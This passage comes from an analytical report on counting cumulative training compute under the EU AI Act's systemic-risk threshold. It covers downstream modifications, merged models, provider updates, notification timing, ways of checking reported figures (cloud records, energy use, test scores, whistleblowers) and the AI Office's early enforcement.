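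With pre-training fixed at 9.00 × 10^24 FLOP, later work could grow to almost 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP before it reached 20 per cent of the total, and the true total could approach 1.125 × 10^25. A regulator could account for the unreported part by dividing the reported figure by 0.8, which assumes that this part is as large as the certificate allows. For the example model, this gives 1.125 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But a developer whose true total was 9.00 × 10^24 would also be counted as above the threshold, unless it provided the detailed records that the exemption was meant to make unnecessary.

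## Models built on other models: inherited compute, modifications and updates

The totals for the example model assume that one developer ran every stage and kept the records. In practice, different companies often run different stages. Suppose Firm A releases the example model's parameters, Firm B tunes them for legal work, and Firm C averages B's version with a model from another developer. C's final file is the product of all this training. C can count the model's parameters from the file, but can't tell how many tokens anyone used to train it.

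Each firm knows its own part. A has records of the original training but can't follow what people do with the downloaded parameters. B knows what it added, and it can apply 6ND to A's pre-training if A has published the number of tokens. That gives 9.00 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the EU total of 1.061 × 10^25, because it omits A's rollouts and private synthetic data, which B can't see. C needs figures from A, B and the other model's developer, and it has to know whether the two models it merged started from the same base.

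According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents that providers must write for the authorities include the computational resources they used. Providers must also write separate documents for companies that build on their models, covering the model's architecture, its parameters and the type and origin of its training data. The FAQ doesn't list compute among the contents of this second set, so these companies may not learn how much was used to train the original model. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk may not have to write either set.

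### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that changes another company's model without acting on that company's behalf. The European Commission considers it the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

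The limit is relative because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. If both companies train all the parameters in the ordinary way, the parameter count cancels out and the test becomes a comparison of token counts. A company modifying a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens would then need to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens of its own to reach the limit. Ordinary instruction tuning uses less than 2 per cent of pre-training compute, which is far below the limit. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach it. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably does, since 85 per cent of its compute reportedly came from Cursor's own training of an open model.

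The test uses the Commission's two definitions of training compute, which can lead to opposite results. If the original model poses systemic risk, the cumulative total applies. A third of the example model's total is 3.54 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier that used 4 × 10^24 on reasoning RL would exceed it. If the original model is just under the systemic-risk threshold, only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates counts. At 10N per token, updates make up 2.4 × 10^24 of the modifier's 4 × 10^24, well below a third of the original's roughly 9.6 × 10^24. The modifier would then not have a provider's duties for the same work, unless generating rollouts also counts as a direct contribution.

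A modifier that exceeds the limit only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Who counts as the modifier can also be unclear. If B tunes A's model through A's online service, A still holds the parameters, and the Commission treats control over them as an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later AI Office FAQ also links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control. If the tuning counts as A's, its compute goes into A's total.

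#### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
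| Example model, 1.061 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A model of 9.0 × 10^24 without systemic risk | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For models classified by compute, the fixed limit is always the lower of the two, so modifiers have a reason to find out how much compute the original model used. The difference is largest for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Without the compute figure, a company tuning a 100-billion-parameter model of this kind would become a provider after about 56 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The Commission refers modifiers to its annex for estimating the original compute, with the same 30 per cent error margin. An outsider's guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten is far outside that margin, so a modifier with nothing better would have to use the fixed limit.

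### Two modifications, each below a third

The example model's total rounds to 10^25 FLOP. This example assumes that Firm A has notified the Commission that the model poses systemic risk. Firm B trains the model further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 5 trillion tokens. Firm C then trains B's version with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, without merging it with any other model.

| Firm | FLOP added | Share of A's compute | Total so far |
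|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 × 10^25 | | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| B | 3 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| C | 3 × 10^24 | 30% | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Under the guidelines, probably nobody has to report the 1.6 × 10^25 total. A must keep track of its own training and any done on its behalf, but not of B's or C's. Neither B nor C exceeds the one-third threshold, so neither becomes the provider of a new model. C would have to count the full total only if it were a provider, because the requirement to include the compute behind existing parameters applies only to providers.

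The result depends on who does the work. If B made both modifications, they would total 60 per cent, and B should count as a provider, although the guidelines don't explicitly require a modifier to add up its own successive changes. If B and C were A's contractors, all 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards A's model.

It is also unclear whether C's "original" model is A's or B's. C's addition is under the limit either way, at 30 per cent of A's compute and 23 per cent of the compute behind B's version. If C added 4 × 10^24, it would be over the limit measured against A's model (40 per cent) but under it measured against B's (31 per cent). If each addition is measured against the previous version, eight modifiers could each add just under a third and together raise the total compute almost tenfold, with none of them exceeding the limit.

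In this case A has at least assessed the original model's systemic risks. The gap is more serious if the original is just below the threshold. Suppose A's total were 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. B's 3 × 10^24 would bring it to 1.29 × 10^25, but B would still have used less than a third of A's compute, so neither company would have had to assess the model for systemic risk. A single modification that stays under a third can take any model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold.

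In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office proposed a rule for modifying models that didn't pose systemic risk. A modifier that knew the original model's total compute, or could reasonably be expected to know it, would have had to add its own compute to that total and take on the systemic-risk duties if the sum exceeded 10^25. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the risks. The final guidelines don't include the rule.

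The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that B or C had changed the model significantly. Even then, the notification might not include the full total, because a provider reports the compute that triggered its duty to notify. For a modifier of a systemic-risk model, that could be the modification's 3 × 10^24 rather than the whole 1.6 × 10^25.

C is best placed to add up the total compute because it releases the final model, but it needs A and B to pass on their figures. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends contracts between providers and licensees to deal with unclear responsibilities, and such a contract could require each firm to hand over a running total. That wouldn't help with parameters that anyone can download under a standard licence. The AI Office can't easily collect the missing figures either. Its first formal requests,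 in August 2026, went to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and B and C would not count as providers of the modified model.

### Merged parameters

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. The simplest method is to average them position by position, which requires models of the same shape. Averaging ten models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 10^12 FLOP, roughly as much as training the example model on two tokens. Almost all the compute behind a merged model is therefore inherited.

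When models are combined, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce all of their parameters, but its guidelines don't cover models that share part of their training. Erben and colleagues propose counting the shared compute once and adding the compute unique to each model.

Checkpoint averaging can lead to compute being counted more than once. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Suppose the example model's developer averages the checkpoints saved after 13, 14 and 15 trillion tokens. Adding up the compute behind each checkpoint gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed only 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because the later checkpoints include all the training of the earlier ones. The Commission's wording fits the lower figure, since it refers to compute that a developer actually used.

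When separate versions of one model are merged, the compute used to train their shared base is also counted only once. If one company spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP training the example model's pre-trained base (9 × 10^24 FLOP) on code and another spends 3 × 10^23 training it on medicine, a merged model has a total of 9.8 × 10^24. Counting the base twice would give 1.88 × 10^25 and put the model over the threshold. A company that merges two models without knowing their history can't tell which total is correct.

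#### Models joined as experts

A developer can also keep the parameters of several models side by side, as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute of the largest model here, instead of the sum for all the models, because they argue that joined models mostly draw on abilities they already had.

Suppose a developer has ten models, each with 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The table assumes that the Commission would also count shared compute once, and it leaves out any training after the models are combined.

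| How the ten models are related and combined | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copies saved near the end of one run, averaged | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Shared base of 9 × 10^24, different later training, averaged | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Trained separately, averaged | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Trained separately, joined as experts | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Trained separately on different media, such as text and images, then fused | 10^26 | 10^26 |
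| Trained separately and kept separate, with software choosing which one answers | 10^25 each | 10^25 each |

The two approaches differ only for models joined as experts, where the gap is tenfold. Adding up the compute probably overstates what such a model can do, because ten models that learned much the same things from similar text won't match one model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

But counting only the largest model's compute fits poorly with the other rules that Erben and colleagues propose. A model that averages ten sets of parameters into one is assigned a total of 10^26, while a model that keeps all ten sets as experts is assigned a tenth of that. The result can also depend on how a model is classified, because a text model and an image model joined together could count either as experts or as a fused model. Erben and colleagues accept that developers could hide compute by joining one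 large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no sign that developers would do this widely, and they suggest reconsidering whether to sum the models' compute if it happens.

The Commission's sum is the safer choice for a threshold. If a provider's total overstates its model's abilities, the provider can present evidence to the Commission that the model doesn't belong among the most advanced. If the total is too low, the provider has no duty to notify, and the Commission would have to discover the model and designate it on its own initiative.

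It is also unclear how the one-third rule applies to merged models. Suppose a company merges two models that others trained separately, each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the company's own compute counts as the modification, it uses almost none and isn't a provider, although the merged total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second model's training counts too, the modification equals 100 per cent of the original model's compute, above the one-third threshold. The guidelines support the second reading only indirectly, because their requirement to include the compute behind combined parameters applies to cumulative totals.

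### Updates by the same provider

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. It treats anything the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model, whether or not the model is already on the market. Orrick reads this to mean that a provider's own later versions are never new models, however much compute they take. The AI Office's draft would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it exceeded certain limits, roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk duties.

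If Firm A had done B's and C's training itself, it would have one model with a total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would be responsible for all of it. This rule is simpler than the one for modifiers, but under it a model's total can keep growing after release. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total will cross that threshold.

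Suppose A had released the example model after instruction tuning and DPO, before any reasoning RL and without the private synthetic data. Its total would have been 9.01 × 10^24 FLOP. If A then published an update every three months, each using 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the fifth update, fifteen months after release, would bring the total to 1.0007 × 10^25 FLOP. A would have to notify the Commission earlier if it had planned all five updates in advance.

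Recital 111 of the AI Act seems to conflict with the Commission's approach, because it describes cumulative compute as work done "prior to deployment". The two are consistent if each update counts as deployed only when the provider releases it, since the update's training then happens before its deployment.

Under continual training, the provider keeps training the model while people use it, so the compute total is never final. If A trained the model on 10 billion new tokens a day, each day would add 6 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as the whole instruction-tuning run, and the total would pass 10^25 FLOP after about five and a half months. Any published figure would need a date and a version number. The total never falls, even if the model forgets some of what it learned earlier.

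Compute is harder to count for versions developed in parallel. Suppose A makes five specialised versions from the same 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and uses another 3 × 10^23 on each. Each version took 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting the shared pre-training, and all five together took 1.05 × 10^25. The guidelines don't settle which figure to use. Legally the five versions are one model, which suggests the larger figure. But the Commission's general rule covers only compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and a medical version gains nothing from the training of a coding version, so the smaller figure fits that rule better.

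A pre-training run from random parameters creates a new model, whose compute count starts at zero. If the provider starts from the old parameters instead, the compute used to train them carries over, so the total is the same whether the result is a new model or an update. The paperwork may differ, since each model needs its own documentation. The Commission sets no minimum size for a "large" pre-training run, so DeepSeek's 944 billion tokens of continued pre-training, about 6 per cent of the original run's compute, could be hard to classify.

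### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a method that doesn't need the missing compute records. They would test the original and modified models and treat the modified one as new if the difference in what they do is large enough. This would apply whether the change came from a provider's internal work or from learning during use.

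Their preferred method measures both models' abilities in four broad areas and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

This sum can show the effect of a chain of modifications. Suppose a regulator set the limit at 0.5, and B and C each raised the model's level in one area by 0.3. Neither step would exceed the limit, but C's version would differ from A's original by 0.6. If C instead reversed B's change, the difference would be zero, but the compute would still have grown by 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators would have to compare each version with A's original, because they would miss gradual change if they compared it only with the previous version.

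The other method compares answers to individual test questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If it is 60 per cent and the models actually agree 90 per cent of the time, the similarity is 0.75. This measure can detect changes that leave overall ability the same, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities because general-purpose models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can do.

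Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute as a cheaper substitute for measuring changes in a model's abilities directly, but one that researchers would first have to validate. For each common type of modification, researchers would vary the compute, measure how much the model's abilities changed, and set a limit only if compute predicted the change. The Commission bases its one-third rule on its expectation that this much compute will change a model significantly, and its guidelines cite no such experiments. A single limit may also not suit every modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, and that storing parameters with fewer bits can change a model's behaviour without any training.

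Testing works even when nobody kept compute records, as long as the tester has access to both models. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set the limit and expect the tests to be moderately burdensome. Their method could replace the one-third rule, but it can't produce the cumulative FLOP figure that the 10^25 threshold requires.

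## Reporting the total and checking it

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. The figure it reports is therefore often a forecast. Pre-training compute is easy to forecast because the developer chooses the model's size and the number of tokens in advance. Post-training compute is much harder to forecast, and harder for a regulator to check afterwards.

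### When a developer knows

The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have already reserved the chips by then. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer could know the total:

| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before pre-training | Approximate number of parameters, most compute available |
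| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough number of parameters, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | First day | First measurements of compute use |
| End of training | Typically after 2 to 6 months | Final compute |

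They recommend notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is too uncertain before that, and once training starts, the developer is already spending most of the money. But they give conflicting timings for this point. The table puts it at most two weeks before pre-training, while their summary says developers typically decide how much compute to use three to four weeks before.

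The difference matters because of the two-week notification deadline. Pre-training the example model takes 26 days. If its developer knows the total four weeks ahead, the deadline falls two weeks before training starts. If it commits the chips only two days ahead, the deadline falls on the twelfth day of training, when the developer has used almost half of the pre-training compute. The AI Act also requires notification "without delay", so two weeks is the maximum.

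In its notification, the provider must give the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it calculated the estimate. The Commission's guidelines don't require a figure for each stage. The example model's EU total of 1.061 × 10^25 would be reported as 1.1 × 10^25, which could mean anything from 1.05 to 1.15 × 10^25. That range is as large as the compute used for all of the model's reasoning RL. Erben and colleagues would have providers give more detail, including the chips and expected utilisation for each stage, and report again when training ends and when the model is final.

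### Why the forecast is weakest for post-training

In reasoning RL, the number of tokens depends partly on how the model behaves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts became longer during training, and the number of rollouts a developer discards depends on how often the model succeeds. A developer may also wait for the first results before deciding how long to train.

Suppose the example model's developer expects rollouts to average 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000. It would forecast 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for reasoning RL and a total of 9.9 × 10^24, so it wouldn't notify the Commission. If the rollouts then average 20,000 tokens, the total passes 10^25 on the fifth day of a 12-day stage. Even if the developer realised on the first day that this would happen, the two-week notification period would end after the stage had finished.

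Planning time is also shorter when a developer trains an existing model further. Erben and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't have to design a new model and may need fewer scaling experiments, so some of the points in the table move closer together or disappear. Continual training has no single moment of commitment, so they suggest that a provider should notify when it adopts a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

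The Commission requires providers to keep monitoring compute even after they forecast that it will stay below the threshold. This works only if the provider keeps a running total across teams and training stages, including the compute used to generate rollouts on other clusters.

### What developers publish

Erben and colleagues say that developers rarely report compute, and that those who do often don't explain how they calculated it. In 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models they knew of that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

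More developers have since published figures, but these are hard to add up. DeepSeek gave a percentage of pre-training cost, Cursor gave a multiple of an earlier model's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic gave only an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. A study of Olmo 3 comes closer to a full account by reporting tokens and chip-hours for separate stages, but readers still have to convert these into FLOP. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper is more useful than any of these for tracing compute by stage, because it lists the compute of pre-training, instruction tuning and RLHF side by side.

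EU law has done little to change what the public can see. Providers must document compute, training time and energy consumption for the authorities, but they have to supply this documentation only on request. The AI Act gives the number of FLOP as an example of what to record and doesn't require a breakdown by stage. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, but many have published only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

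Developers that disclose little may still keep good internal records. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to account carefully for its compute because compute is so expensive. This gives good reason to expect reliable chip-hours for a whole cluster, but less reason to expect reliable figures for each stage, since instruction tuning, for example, consists of short runs that are often repeated.

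### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed totals

If a developer has published its own figure, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates the total and fills gaps in the inputs with assumptions. For example, OpenAI disclosed that an early image model, ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, but not which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent utilisation and chose a 16-bit format because a major company had trained the model in 2020. At a top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For another model, a small medical one called MedBERT, the missing details about number format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

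When Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from test scores, it checks its fitted curves by leaving out some scores and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models that turned compute into ability about as efficiently as Llama 3 or better, since older models would have needed more compute for the same scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects test scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

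Epoch AI's documentation doesn't make clear whether the database's column for total training compute includes fine-tuning, which also has its own column. The total for the example model could therefore be 9.0 × 10^24 or 1.0007 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding the fine-tuning column to the larger figure would count post-training twice. Epoch AI also gives a single confidence grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three, so a well-documented compute figure can have a low grade because the dataset's size is unknown.

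### Comparing two estimates from the same provider

Suppose the example model's developer reports only its pre-training compute, 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and leaves out the synthetic data and all post-training. The Commission's count would be 1.061 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. In this case, the developer could leave the same stages out of both, reporting 15 trillion tokens for one and 26 days of chip time for the other, and the two would still agree. The comparison is better at catching accidental errors, such as using the dataset's size as D when the model went through it many times.

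Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that this check can't reliably detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs and the regulator has no direct access to the hardware.

The proposed averages could let a dishonest provider bring its total below the threshold. Suppose the architecture-based estimate is correct at 1.06 × 10^25 and the provider halves the hardware-based one. The geometric mean is then 7.5 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean 7.1 × 10^24, both well below the threshold. Averaging makes sense for honest errors in either direction, but a regulator looking for misreporting should examine the gap between the two estimates before averaging them.

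### Cloud records and connected clusters

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has independent records, because it already collects data on computing jobs for billing and performance monitoring. In the example, these records would cover about 45 days on 10,000 H100s: a week for the synthetic data, 26 days for pre-training and 12 for reasoning RL. The AI Office could then ask what the chips were used for in the 19 days missing from the developer's report.

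The records alone wouldn't be enough to answer that question. The developer could reply that it had spent those days on failed experiments, which don't count towards the EU total, or on serving customers. The records also wouldn't give the correct FLOP count. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, 45 days come to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 50 per cent more than the true figure. Erben and colleagues therefore treat estimates from rented capacity as an upper bound.

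Developers can also avoid this check by dividing the work among several cloud companies. If the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, the records are less independent. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version of the check, in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support their reports.

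A regulator could also keep a register of large clusters to find developers who report nothing. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. The example model's cluster is a tenth of that size but reached the EU threshold in less than two months, so a European register would need a much lower limit.

#### Why pre-training is easier to see

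Pre-training needs many chips with very fast connections, because all the chips work on the same update. If a batch contains 16 million tokens, as in Llama 3's pre-training, the example model completes an update about every 2.4 seconds. For each update, the chips must combine the adjustments for 100 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A customer who rents thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is therefore probably training a large model.

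Generating rollouts doesn't need such a cluster. A small group of chips with a copy of the model can write an answer without exchanging data with any other group. The example model's 10^12 rollout tokens amount to a few terabytes of text over 12 days. The groups need new parameters from time to time but can keep working while they wait. The developer can therefore spread generation over many sites and cloud companies. To a cloud company, the work looks much like answering customers' queries, since both consist of forward passes.

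For the example model, generation takes only 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the EU total, and the updates still need connected chips. But if the developer had to generate 100 tokens for every token it trained on, generation would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the EU threshold without any of the work that makes pre-training conspicuous.

### Shared chips

Developers can run two programs on the same chip, for example one that generates rollouts and one that answers customers. A log might show that the chip achieved 30 per cent of its top speed, but not how much of that came from each program. Erben and colleagues explain that utilisation can be measured for only one process at a time.

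A provider could avoid the problem by using separate chips for work that counts and work that doesn't. But this can slow training, because the programs then have to exchange data between chips. Erben and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't exclude particular techniques, so that nobody has to separate the two kinds of work.

The European Commission's definition excludes some training compute. In PPO, for instance, it counts the value model's forward pass but not its backward pass, although the same program may run both on the same chip within seconds. Chip-hours and average utilisation can't separate the two. The provider has to calculate each part from the architecture, so the regulator needs the design details that the hardware-based method was meant to keep private.

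### Energy use

Energy records can help check the total because providers must document energy consumption anyway, and meter readings don't depend on the developer's own calculations. Epoch AI's database estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the power of its chips by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 to cover cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 13.8 megawatts. The example model's 26 days of pre-training would use about 8.7 gigawatt-hours, and the full 45 days about 14.9.

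A regulator who received the second figure with a report that covered only pre-training would notice the difference. But energy use mostly indicates how long the chips ran, and converting it into FLOP still requires knowing their utilisation. Using the pre-training ratio of FLOP to energy for all 45 days would again give about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In practice the error would be smaller, because chips use less than their peak power while they wait for data.

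The check also depends on how the provider obtained its energy figure. The Act accepts estimated energy consumption, and a provider may have calculated this from the same chip-hours that it used for its compute estimate. The regulator would then be comparing two figures derived from the same data. For an independent check, it would need meter readings detailed enough to separate one cluster's consumption over one period from that of the rest of the data centre.

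### Test scores

Regulators can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This needs no confidential information and works even for a model that nobody has reported. Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models that appear clearly below the threshold.

The method is too imprecise to detect the 15 per cent of compute missing from the example developer's report. It is worst at detecting post-training compute, because scores don't rise in proportion to it. Tülu 3 405B, for example, made a large gain on one chat test after DPO. An honestly reported model could therefore look suspicious, and a model given a lot of reinforcement learning on one kind of task could show little of it in its average score. Better data or a strong teacher can also produce the same pattern as hidden compute, and the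 Commission doesn't count the teacher's training. An unusual score is a reason to ask further questions, but it doesn't prove that the report is false.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no outside record contains, such as whether the final model used a dataset or whether a "failed experiment" really failed. EU whistleblower protections apply to breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a whistleblower tool. A tip from the reinforcement learning team could be enough to expose the stage missing from the example model's report.

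Such tips depend on someone noticing the omission and being willing to report it. Compute is spread across teams, and an employee who runs the rollouts may never see the figure sent to the European Commission. Companies that build on a model can complain through a separate channel if they think the original provider has broken its obligations, as described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). However, they may not know enough about how much compute the provider used to recognise an error.

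More reliable evidence would require chips that log their own activity, with inspectors to read the logs and track who owns the chips. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective, but the technology wasn't available in 2025. The system would also require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the European Commission, the AI Office spent the year before enforcement began receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them about compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that fails to notify can be fined, and the Commission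 can still classify its model as posing systemic risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models in use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reported requests to dozens of companies.

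The subjects Virkkunen described don't include training compute, but some providers may have had to supply it anyway. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria and to have prepared their documentation. Both tasks involve a compute figure. But there is no public sign that the AI Office has asked for compute by stage or checked a provider's total against other records.

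*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a follow-up request to OpenAI and Anthropic that also concentrated on safety incidents: their number, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made. The same issue covers an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

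The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 people in July. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. Erben and colleagues had projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at various dates from August 2025 to August 2026. At the low end, the unit would have more than one person per model, and at the high end, about 50 models per person. The unit also has to evaluate models and follow up incidents, so it could reconstruct the compute of only a few models stage by stage.

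## What an incomplete count means for compute thresholds

An incomplete compute total can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. It can also leave out training that improved the model far more than its share of the FLOP suggests. A complete count puts the model on the correct side of the threshold, but it still understates how much that training improved the model.

### How many models a missing item affects

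For the example model, leaving out the synthetic data and everything after pre-training lowers the EU total by 15 per cent. Most other omissions are about this size or smaller. The main exceptions are training a teacher or data generator, running a very large teacher, and building on another company's model.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that the exact measurement method wasn't critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two is six months of growth, and the example model's missing compute is about six weeks' worth.

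*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a rough idea of how many models such errors could affect. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, of which 81 exceed 10^26, leaving about 84 in between.

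If those 84 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 25 have totals below 2 × 10^25. Their reported totals would fall below the EU threshold if every developer reported half the true figure. An omission as large as the example model's would put about six below the threshold.

### Ability gained per FLOP

A small amount of training can change what a model can do much more than it changes the compute total. The 1.3-billion-parameter model mentioned under instruction tuning rose from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with about 2 per cent more compute. According to Erben and colleagues, models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent on this test. Similar fine-tuning brought even models with 125 million parameters to 63 per cent.

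The fine-tuning data was synthetic, and the 2 per cent figure appears to exclude the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues also note that small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and they cite research suggesting that reasoning improves more broadly from about 1.6 billion parameters.

Reasoning RL has produced larger gains. In their joint article, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers compare GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's o1 model set to reason at length. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The writers believe spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed these scores. But o1-high also uses more compute for each answer, so training explains only part of the gain.

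For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the joint article understates the gain per FLOP because it uses the early estimate that put reinforcement learning at a fifth of pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning added less than 1 per cent to pre-training compute, and the model's score on the AIME competition rose about fivefold, although longer answers also contributed. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1-Zero would still be far below the threshold if every rollout were counted.

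Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, gives a range of 5 to 30. On some tasks, a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an unimproved model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates cover prompting methods and tools as well as further training, and they vary widely by task.

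These gains don't continue at the same rate, as OpenAI's chart for o1 and the S-shaped curve found by Khatri and colleagues both indicate. Large reasoning RL stages therefore probably improve a model less per FLOP than small ones, but they are easier to see in the total. A compute threshold works least well for a short, effective stage that hardly changes the count.

### When models change hands between stages

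*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), one of the best-known critiques of the approach, argues that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail, partly because nobody had specified how to count FLOP across a model's life.

Developers often release models publicly between training stages, and others can then continue training them. Hooker points out that the most downloaded models on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face are base models, which are the most suitable for further pre-training. As more developers share models at different stages, adding up the total FLOP becomes harder. Calculating the total may be impossible for decentralised training, in which many participants contribute their own hardware and keep their data private.

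Heim and Koessler would avoid most of this problem by counting only pre-training. They give three reasons:

- Research on how models improve with scale mostly relates performance to pre-training compute.
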